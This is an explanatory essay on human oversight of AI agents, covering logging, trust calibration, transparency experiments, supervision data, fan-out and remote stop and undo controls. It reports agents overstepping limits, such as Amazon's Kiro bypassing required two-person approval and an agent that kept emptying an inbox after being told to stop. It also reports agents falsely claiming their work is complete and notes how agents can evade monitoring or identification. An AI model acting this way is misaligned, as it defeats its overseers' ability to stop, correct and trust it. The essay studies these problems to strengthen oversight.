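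Developers have since adopted forms of monitoring. In September 2026 OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour, which it said took significant computing power. Its internal version can page a person, who can stop the work. Such a system could catch an agent that gets around a security control, but it is unlikely to flag 40 letters in a photo folder. Logging was already common in 2024, when Chan and colleagues noted that software for building agents recorded some of the agents' actions. Identifiers are harder to introduce because developers and the services their agents visit have to agree on them. An agent can also avoid identifying itself by clicking through a website as a person would, and someone who runs an agent on their own computer can bypass the company that would have attached the identifier.

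Even a complete log shows only the agent's actions, which may look the same whatever the reason for them. The owner's log would show her backup folders moving into Documents, but she couldn't tell from it whether the agent had misread her request or merged the folders to tidy them. A log of a long run is also more than most people will read, as the experiments with traces found, so someone has to decide what to pull out of it.

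Logs can also expose the people they are supposed to protect. If an agent handles someone's email, shopping and tax papers, its log records much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or the companies running agents could use these logs for surveillance. They recommend collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and giving investigators the least detail they need. Totals or records without names may be enough for some purposes.

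Privacy also conflicts with the need to keep logs long enough. Some cloud providers were already promising business customers that they would not log their use of language models, and Google, under its version of this promise, deleted records after 72 hours. Deletion would protect the owner's tax papers, but if she didn't notice a missing contract until the following week, the provider's record of what happened to it would be gone.

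## When does seeing more make trust more accurate?

A status card built from reliable records gives the desktop's owner accurate information, but she still has to decide which runs to accept and which to check or redo. Designers often expect that showing her more of the agent's work will improve those decisions. Many test this by asking people how much they trust the agent, but a higher rating is an improvement only if people trusted the agent too little before.

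### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They borrow a model from psychology in which beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude to it, which shapes her intentions and then her behaviour. Other factors can also affect whether she relies on it. The owner may trust her agent with photographs but sort them herself because writing the request would take longer. She may distrust it with tax papers but use it anyway because the deadline is tonight. Self-confidence also matters, since operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control.

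How much people trust AI can therefore differ from how much they rely on it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites research in which trust was a main driver of delegation to AI, and other research in which people's stated trust did not match their actual reliance.

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a machine can do:

- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.
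- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an agent sorts 99% of screenshots correctly but only 70% of scanned letters, and its owner trusts it almost equally with both, her trust has poor resolution.
- **Specificity** is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With functional specificity, the owner trusts the agent separately for photographs and tax papers. With temporal specificity, her trust changes when the agent's capability does, for instance after a software update.

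Pochampally and colleagues observed that students trusted the same agent less with an email than with a timetable, so the students' trust had some functional specificity. It may still have been poorly calibrated, because they could have been reacting to the missing confirmation step rather than to the quality of the email.

Trust also changes slowly. In experiments with simulated industrial plants, operators' trust fell most immediately after a fault, but some of the effect lingered, and trust took time to recover after the machine was working properly again. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one, probably because operators could learn to work around the constant fault. People who stop using a machine may also never see that it has improved. For example, an owner who gave up on her agent after one bad run would have no new runs to judge it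 by.

### How a better score can hide more errors

Suppose a company redesigns its agent's display and tests both versions on the same 100 runs, of which 90 are right. The last column shows what would happen if the user accepted every run without looking.

| | Old display | New display | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right runs accepted | 85 | 89 | 90 |
| Right runs rejected | 5 | 1 | 0 |
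| Wrong runs rejected | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong runs accepted | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Correct judgements | 91 | 92 | 90 |

The company could truthfully announce that the new display raised accuracy from 91% to 92%, even though the user now misses seven of the ten errors instead of four. Her over-reliance rate, the share of wrong runs she accepts, has risen from 40% to 70%. Her under-reliance rate, the share of right runs she rejects, has fallen from 5.6% to 1.1%. Overall accuracy rose because right runs are so much more common that the small improvement on them outweighs the large loss on wrong runs.

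Accepting everything scores 90%, almost as high as people score with either display. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition in which appropriate reliance is people's ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act on the difference. Under this definition, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying, even if they do well.

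Which display is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

total cost = wrong runs accepted × cost of a missed error + right runs rejected × cost of a needless rejection

Suppose a needless rejection wastes 10 minutes. If a missed error takes two hours to repair, mistakes waste 530 minutes with the old display and 850 with the new one. If a missed error is only a misplaced screenshot that takes five minutes to find, mistakes waste 70 minutes with the old display and 45 with the new one. Leaving aside the time people spend reading each display, which a full comparison would count, the old one is better whenever a missed error wastes more than about 13 minutes. Researchers therefore need to report both error rates, since readers can't work them out from an accuracy score and may lose very different amounts of time to each kind of mistake.

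Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two possible reasons for the change. The user may have become better at telling right runs from wrong ones, or she may just have become readier to accept. The theory measures sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(share of wrong runs rejected) − z(share of right runs rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong runs rejected) + z(share of right runs rejected)]

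Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the user is better at telling wrong runs from correct ones, and a higher c means she needs more evidence of a problem before she rejects a run. With the new display, d′ falls from 1.85 to 1.76 and c rises from 0.67 to 1.41, so the user is no better at spotting errors but much more willing to accept runs. Ten wrong runs are too few for precise estimates, but the example shows how a display can raise acceptance, and probably trust ratings, without helping anyone judge the work.

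### The case for showing more

The best evidence that visibility helps comes from military research on supervised machines. In 2014 Jessie Chen and other researchers proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. It adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness into three kinds of information that a machine should provide:

1. its current state, goals and plans
2. its reasoning, including the constraints it considered
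3. its predictions, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty

In a report, the Australian defence research organization DST Group counted five early experiments that varied how much of this information people saw. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three programmes of such research.

| Machine | What the fuller displays added | Decisions or understanding | Reported trust |
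|---|---|---|---|
| Robot carrying a squad's supplies | Reasoning, then predictions, then uncertainty | Understanding and prediction of the robot improved with predictions; uncertainty added nothing | Highest with predictions |
| RoboLeader, which suggests routes for a convoy | A reason, then the age of the information | Best with the reason alone | Lowest with the reason alone |
| Planner for unmanned vehicles defending a base | Reasoning, then predictions with uncertainty | Best with all three levels | Rose with each level |
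| The same planner, with a changed display | Predictions, then uncertainty | Best with everything, but slower | Rose with more information |

The most direct evidence that seeing more can make trust more accurate comes from the planner in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). People reviewed plans suggested by a simulated agent and chose which to carry out. With the fullest display, they were best at following the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones, and they were no slower and reported no extra workload. Their trust also rose, probably deservedly, since they were relying on the agent more accurately. In the later version of the planner, people again decided best with the fullest display but took longer.

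The robot experiment is weaker evidence. Each participant watched for threats while monitoring the robot through four displays. Differences between the displays accounted for about a tenth of the variation in trust ratings (an eta squared of 0.097). People understood the robot better when they could see its predictions, but that doesn't show whether their higher trust matched its reliability.

People can report more trust in an agent while making worse decisions with it, as happened in the first of two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended new routes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour. The second group chose better routes and was less complacent. Adding the information's age removed this benefit, and the third group, like the first, made worse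 decisions and reported more trust.

The age of a fog report is relevant but hard to interpret, because after an hour the fog might have cleared or thickened. The participants also had little information about the new route. In the second experiment they had information about both routes, and the effect of RoboLeader's reasons depended on the person. Whenever RoboLeader gave its reasons, people who said they were not prone to complacency did better than those who said they were.

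### When taking part didn't help

Research on agents that do everyday errands has produced a less encouraging result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant running on GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, changing an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the original plans were flawless and three had faults.

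The study varied how much control participants had over the agent's plan and over its execution. Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Some could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent worked, while others had to accept the results. After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a correct outcome or distrusted a wrong one. The averages below exclude cases in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse.

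| Plan | Execution | Correct results | Trust matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | 54% | 66% |
| Automatic | User could intervene | 53% | 65% |
| User could edit | Automatic | 50% | 64% |
| User could edit | User could intervene | 58% | 65% |

Involvement made almost no difference to whether trust matched the result, and it didn't significantly change general trust in the assistant. But it increased workload, and people were less confident about the stages they took part in.

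The figures for individual tasks suggest why. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the flawless and the faulty ones. "The plans look nice," one participant wrote. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, but few people noticed that the plan broke it. None of the results were right when people couldn't edit the plan, and 10% to 13% were right when they could.

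Editing the agent's plan could also make the results worse. The agent set the alarm correctly 95% of the time when it planned and acted without human involvement, but 75% of the time when people edited the plan before the agent carried it out alone.

One of the study's measures should be interpreted with care, because He et al. asked participants whether carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome but scored their answers by whether the plan itself was flawless. The credit card plan was faulty, but the agent still paid the bill correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs. Someone who trusted that plan was therefore usually right about the outcome but counted as miscalibrated. The plan for the Japan trip was flawless, but the agent then chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. People who trusted that plan counted as calibrated, even though only 6% of fully automatic runs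 were correct.

The execution measure avoids this problem, but its results are still discouraging. For the trip to Japan, at least 57% of people in the fully automatic group trusted a wrong result. Those who could intervene got more trips right, about 23%, so involvement sometimes improved the work but not people's judgement of it.

The study tested involvement rather than visibility. People who could step in also had more to do, and no group saw predictions or measures of uncertainty like those in the planner's display. A current agent would make fewer mistakes than the one in the study, but its faulty plans would probably look at least as convincing.

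### What people do with what they see

Experiments in 2026 have begun to measure people's decisions as well as their trust, but most test chatbot answers rather than whole agent runs. The small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and Zhang, which did examine agent runs, found that people checked faster and felt more confident but did not clearly catch more errors.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to isolate the effect of explanations. They gave high school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which most couldn't solve on their own. Each of 125 people judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and the even split between right and wrong answers.

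| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The full reasoning and the two-sided arguments gave the same overall accuracy, but a single accuracy score is not enough to judge them. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the full reasoning accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Those who saw both sides accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, the eight-point gap in wrong answers rejected amounts to only about eight judgements, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

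Trust ratings don't reliably reveal such differences. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in an AI model's answers about research papers to evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people both reported more trust and accepted more answers when a language model provided the supporting information than when they had a PDF or a selection of top passages.

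More detail can also make a reviewer too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this in AI models that check other models' work. Five models were given restaurant recommendations with customer reviews as evidence. Only the labels on the evidence and the thoroughness of the check described in an accompanying trace varied. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whatever the trace. But the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the correct ones without a trace and 96% with the most detailed trace. Results for two Claude models barely changed.

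The models raised false alarms partly because they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review reduced the false alarms considerably. The evidence of every error was on the screen, so we can conclude little from the experiment about hidden errors, and people may react differently from AI reviewers. But labelling is easy and would help human readers too. For example, a status card that reads "Price not found" is much more useful if it also names the ticket.

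### What decides whether a display helps

The vehicle planner and He's assistant both showed people plans, but the planner's fullest display also showed each plan's predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction was, which people could compare with their mission. In the currency task, the plan looked complete because it listed both transactions. The agent was likely to make its error when turning the plan into actions, which participants couldn't see at that stage.

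He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of a plan. Users would have noticed the missing transaction much more easily if they had seen one action beside a step that called for two. On the desktop, the step "move photographs to Photos" could appear with a few of the affected files, including some with "scan" in their names. A longer explanation of why photographs belong together would add detail without revealing the mistake.

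A polished design can make trust less accurate. Lee and See describe research in which cool colours and a balanced layout increased trust in websites, although neither has any obvious connection to what a site can do. Pilots were also more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

The user must also be able to judge what the display shows. The desktop's owner can recognize a scanned letter, but she may not be able to tell whether a command handles her files safely. Palod's participants could follow an argument about physics without being able to tell that it was wrong. A counterargument, an outside check or a second result to compare would probably help such users more than additional reasoning of the same kind.

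Even knowledgeable users need enough time to examine what a display shows, so it may not help someone who is rushed. In the flight simulations that Lee and See review, people who had several tasks often missed failures in reliable automation, while people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of them. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure also affects how closely software practitioners scrutinize an agent.

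Occasionally doing a task by hand may help people notice when automation gets it wrong. In one of the simulations, people who took over a monitoring task from the automation for 10 minutes were substantially better at detecting its failures afterwards. The desktop's owner could occasionally sort a folder herself, which would remind her what the files look like and where mistakes are likely.

Finally, she needs to know how often the agent has gone wrong on similar work. Otherwise, she can see that it guessed a price but has little idea how much to worry. The guess deserves more attention if half of the agent's past guesses were wrong than if nearly all were right.

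### Showing the agent's track record

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and to show how a machine's past performance varied with the situation. Some evidence from older systems supports this. In one case, a display that predicted other aircraft's movements was only partly reliable. Pilots who knew this divided their attention more appropriately between the predictions and the raw data. In another experiment, people gave more weight to reliable sources when the display used brightness to show how reliable each source was.

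A useful record for the desktop agent might look like this. The figures are invented, and each interval shows the range of error rates reasonably consistent with that result.

| Job | Runs checked | Wrong | Error rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting screenshots | 200 | 1 | 0.5% (0% to 3%) |
| Filing scanned papers | 20 | 4 | 20% (6% to 44%) |
| Merging backup folders | 2 | 0 | 0% (0% to 84%) |

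A single score would show that the agent was right in 217 of 222 runs, or 98%. That would encourage the owner to trust it with her scanned papers, where it fails much more often. It would also hide how little evidence two successful merges provide. Showing separate results for each type of task, with the number of runs, helps her decide how much to trust the agent with each one and how sure she can be.

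The record has to come from careful checks, because users' acceptances can be misleading. In the earlier example, the agent was right in 90 of 100 runs. A product that counted acceptances as successes would record 89% with the old display and 96% with the new one. The new display would give the agent a better record even though it let more errors through, and that record could lead people to check even less. An owner could avoid this by choosing runs at random and checking them thoroughly, whether or not anything looked wrong.

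People may also be slow to take in a good record. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that users' beliefs about an AI system often lag behind its true performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether measured reliability would calibrate users' trust better than an agent's own statements of confidence. It seems likely to, given how often agents wrongly report that their work is complete, but this still needs testing with users.

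If an agent is right 90% of the time, its owner can expect about ten of the next 100 runs to be wrong, but even a complete and accurate track record won't show her which ones. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence scores improved people's calibration but not their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. A track record helps the owner decide when to check the agent's work, but she still needs a display that helps her find the error.

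### When it is reasonable not to look

Sometimes the record is good enough that checking isn't worth the time. A check is worthwhile if it costs less than it can be expected to save:

expected saving = error rate × chance that the check catches the error × cost of the error

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each missed error wastes an hour of the owner's time. Checking screenshots would save her about 11 seconds per run on average, which is less than the time the check takes. Even if the true error rate were 3%, it would save only about 65 seconds, so she can reasonably skip it. Checking scanned papers would save more than seven minutes on average, so that check is worth doing.

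*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly suggests full delegation where agents are consistent and safe, and human checkpoints where they are hard to predict. The calculation is reasonable only if the new job resembles the old ones and the agent hasn't changed much. Two hundred good runs with screenshots are weak evidence of how the agent will handle contracts, and a new model or new permissions can make an old record obsolete. The owner should also keep checking a few runs at random so that she notices if the error rate rises.

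People also trust strangers whose work they can't inspect. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Contracts and legal remedies have a similar effect, but the trust they create can be fragile. In one experiment, people who had worked together under a binding contract trusted each other much less once the researchers removed the contract.

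The equivalent for an agent is a safeguard outside its control. If the operating system blocks permanent deletion and a separate service keeps backups, the owner can let the agent sort her photographs without trusting its judgement about duplicates. She is relying on the block and the backups, so she needs to test those, for instance by restoring a file. The backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, which they were not at PocketOS.

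A safeguard covers only the harm it was built to prevent. Backups would recover a deleted contract but wouldn't recall one that the agent had emailed to the wrong client. A spending limit would cap what the agent paid for eggs but wouldn't stop it from buying eggs nobody wanted. A user can reasonably leave an agent unwatched if the mistakes its safeguards don't cover are rare or minor enough to accept, and if she would find out about them in time to fix them.

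## Can people oversee agents they are not watching?

Even when the desktop's owner can reasonably leave her agent alone, she may need to step in if something goes wrong. Oversight is a person's ability to notice, understand, stop and correct what an agent does. Lawmakers and software companies often rely on it as a safeguard, usually by calling for a "human in the loop". If the owner is in the kitchen making dinner, this safeguard depends on what she can find out and do from there.

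### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer needs four things to do this:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognize a risk and choose a response
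- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to be alert
- fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk

How much control an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to ignore its ranking.

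The owner can have causal power without watching. Sterz and colleagues count reversing a bad decision as oversight, as well as intervening during a run. She can still refile 40 misfiled letters, because they will be in Photos when she gets back. She has no power over a permanent deletion that takes nine seconds unless she blocked it beforehand. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. Messaging from her phone was a pseudo-option for the woman whose agent kept emptying her inbox after she told it to stop.

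When the owner is away from the screen, she knows what the agent is doing only if something alerts her. Staying nearby doesn't guarantee that she'll know. Pu and colleagues interviewed daily agent users, one of whom missed the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it. Another couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." The owner might learn more from a clear question sent to her phone than from an hour of scrolling text. But the software can alert her only to problems it detects, and the rule about "scan" files doesn't look like a problem.

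The need for self-control is also a weaker reason to keep watching an agent than it seems. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, which makes the oversight ineffective even though the person is present. Asking an agent's owner to return for one decision demands less of her than an hour of watching, provided she isn't asleep or driving at the time.

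Her intentions are mostly fitting because she would bear the loss herself. The risk is greater when an agent can harm strangers. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but the agent bypassed them, so they were unable to use their authority to stop it.

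An overseer without real power may also feel less involved. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of drone oversight, found that people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. Those perceptions seem accurate. Appointing an overseer without giving her a real choice doesn't make the system safer, although it does give the company someone to blame.

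### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. It divides Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs without manual approval | About 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
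| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to letting Claude work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and needs to interrupt less. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen, and may have supervised differently from the start. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

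The interruption data also provide little evidence about people who leave, because most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. At the peak in early January 2026, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Three months earlier, that threshold was 25 minutes. Most interruptions therefore probably came from people still at their computers.

People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can bring an absent user back, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not ask them at the right moments.

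By mid-2026, many users had chosen to approve fewer actions themselves. Anthropic reported that 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. In August, it stopped making manual approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so beginners now start by giving Claude a degree of independence that earlier users granted gradually.

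Anthropic's autonomy study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement.

Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many runs. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and spread at random, about 80% of runs with 200 actions would contain at least one (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). In reality, irreversible actions cluster. An agent that sorts screenshots may take none, while one that answers customers' emails may take dozens. An owner therefore needs to know which irreversible actions her own agent can take, because she can't learn this from the average.

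### Does using agents make people worse overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much less reassured by human involvement. They claim that people have to assess an agent's actions while it works, because testers can't anticipate every sequence of actions and reviewers miss errors when they see only the output. This is convincing for irreversible actions but too strong for sorting a desktop, where a mistake discovered an hour later may do little harm.

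They then argue that current designs impede this oversight. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging the accuracy, safety and consequences of steps she didn't choose. Judging those steps takes slow, deliberate thought, but a stream of routine decisions encourages quick, habitual answers, and people don't easily switch between the two mid-task. In research they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is the best-supported part of the argument, and the evidence on approval fatigue and unreadable traces is consistent with it.

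Their boldest premise is that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to oversee it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." Bainbridge made a similar observation about industrial operators in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies that link AI use to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models. People use these tools enough for such effects to matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it.

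The evidence for this premise is less direct. Reduced connectivity during a task that software has made easier doesn't show that the writer has lost an ability, and essay writers aren't overseeing agents. Many of the other effects come from handing over the work, which is different from checking it. A developer who reviews an agent's code all day might become worse at writing code but better at reviewing it. To find out, researchers could follow overseers for a year, give them runs with known errors every month, and compare them with people who still do the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues also call for more research in real deployments.

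Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee. Suppose tired users approve any plan with a confident, simple summary, and a developer treats approval as a sign of success when training the next model. That model would learn to write summaries that are easy to approve, even if nobody intended it to. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and cite research in which people preferred and trusted flattering models. That research supports one part of the loop but doesn't show that the whole loop occurs.

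They conclude that developers and organizations that use agents should give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capability. A reader who doubts that overseers' skills erode can still accept this, because the problems with current designs are reason enough. If skills do erode, overseers will need practice and rest as well as better screens.

### What the overseer would need

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six categories. Most would still work if the user was away during the run.

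| Remedy | Example | If the user was away |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Ask what evidence would change her mind before she approves | Works when she returns |
| Decision design | Show a complete batch of related changes for review | Works when she returns |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors and see whether she catches them | Works when she returns |
| Training and exercises | Have her do the task regularly without AI | Doesn't depend on the run |
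| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Someone else can cover her absence |
| Role design | Choose a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving the work | Needs a second person |

An employer can organize shifts and assign separate reviewers to oversee an agent, but a person using one to tidy her own desktop can't. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job a critical but overlooked part of oversight.

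Planting errors in an agent's work can test whether its overseer still catches mistakes, which usage statistics can't show. If she spends less time on each review and rejects less work, she may be getting careless, or the agent may have improved. Suppose the agent goes wrong in one run out of 100 and she reviews five runs a week. A real error will reach her about every 20 weeks, which is too rarely to judge her by. Planting one error in every 20 runs would test her about every four weeks. The planted errors would have to be harmless, realistic and easy to remove afterwards.

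Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. Users may also resist the added friction, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

### The case for checking less often

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. They agree that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can fully make up for an overseer who is exhausted or lacks the right expertise. They also doubt that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary, because agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail.

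A more modest objection, and a harder one to answer, is that as agents become more reliable, people can check them less often, as in the earlier 30-step example, and give each check more attention. Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that governments shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene.

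Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues both reject constant approval. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing work in batches and saving human attention for decisions that need it. They disagree more about how this affects people. Anthropic takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign that they are still monitoring, while Mitchell and colleagues expect attention and skill to fade when people rarely have to intervene.

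Existing data can't settle whether people can oversee agents they are not watching. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That suggests staff had less reason to intervene, but Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the figures don't show how many errors staff overlooked.

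When an agent becomes more reliable, the user has good reason to check its reversible work less often, but the checkpoint before a permanent deletion should stay. She still needs to be able to intervene, even if she seldom does.

### How many agents can one person manage?

People who check less often can also run several agents at once. Researchers who study how people supervise robots call the number one person can manage fan-out, and estimate it as:

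fan-out ≈ (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person spends on each visit to an agent, including working out what has happened and giving new instructions. If each agent can work unattended for 30 minutes and each visit takes 6 minutes, one person can visit five other agents before the first needs attention again, so they can manage six in total. If reviewing the work lengthens each visit to 15 minutes, they can manage only three.

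Six agents is the most she could manage, because visiting them would take the entire 36-minute cycle. If she wanted half her time for other work, she could manage three. If she needed an extra three minutes per visit to remember what each agent was doing, the limit would fall from six to four. Two agents may also need her at once, in which case one has to wait or continue without her.

A more capable agent doesn't necessarily raise the limit. If it can work for an hour but its output takes 12 minutes to review, twice as long as before, one person can still oversee only six agents (60 ÷ 12 + 1). Fan-out rises only when the ratio of neglect time to interaction time rises, so a display that shortens reviews without hiding errors could help as much as a better model.

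The formula can also overstate how many agents a careless supervisor can oversee. Someone who approves everything after a one-minute glance could apparently manage 31 agents, though she would hardly be overseeing any of them. Neglect time is also easy to overestimate, because an agent that is misfiling letters looks as busy as one that is sorting them correctly. An agent's neglect time ends when the likely damage becomes unacceptable, which may be long before the agent stops or asks a question. A supervisor can safely leave an agent for longer if she can easily reverse the damage.

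### Pausing, stopping and undoing from anywhere

Pausing an agent lets it resume where it left off, stopping it ends the run, and undoing reverses its changes. A user who is away needs to be able to do all three remotely.

Like the stop button on the status card, a stop button on a phone should bypass the agent. It should also confirm when the run ended and what the agent last completed. "Stop requested" isn't enough, because the laptop at home may have lost its connection. The command also has to reach anything the agent has started, such as other agents or emails scheduled for later.

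If the phone can't reach the agent, the user needs another way to stop it, such as withdrawing its access through her email provider's website. Designers could also make an agent's permission expire every 20 minutes unless the user or a trusted service renews it, so that losing contact eventually stops the agent. In the meantime, automated monitoring can flag or block some harmful actions, but it can miss mistakes that look like ordinary work.

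Stopping an agent immediately can cause damage. An agent stopped while moving a folder to another disk may have copied half the files and deleted some of the originals. The software should normally complete or reverse the current step before it halts, unless that step is harmful. It should then tell the user what state it left the files in.

As with the Davidovs' photographs, undo works only if an earlier state survives where the agent can't erase it. The user also has to notice the problem in time.

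| Action | What makes it reversible | When undo may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Move a file | A record of its old location | Another file takes its place, or other work depends on the new location |
| Overwrite a document | A saved earlier version | The software discards old versions |
| Delete a file | A protected copy | The copy expires |
| Send an email | A delay before it goes out | The email reaches someone else |
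| Buy groceries | A right to cancel | The shop's deadline passes |

Undo should also preserve the user's own work. If the user edits a contract after the agent moves it, restoring the whole desktop to its earlier state could erase those edits. An undo button that moves only the contract back would keep them.

Some actions can be compensated for but not undone. A refund returns the money for unwanted eggs, but an apology doesn't make a client forget a confidential contract. On Anthropic's scale for harm in coding sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 out of 10 because it is local and fully reversible, while leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

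### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written some of these controls into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

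- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to suit each system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require someone to approve every action or watch continuously. An unattended agent might comply if its overseer received timely alerts and could stop it remotely, but the article doesn't specify how closely the overseer must monitor it.

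Sterz and colleagues found that the Article covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but has little on fitting intentions. They also criticized its uneven detail. It is much easier for a company to demonstrate a stop button than to show that an overseer properly understands a system's limits.

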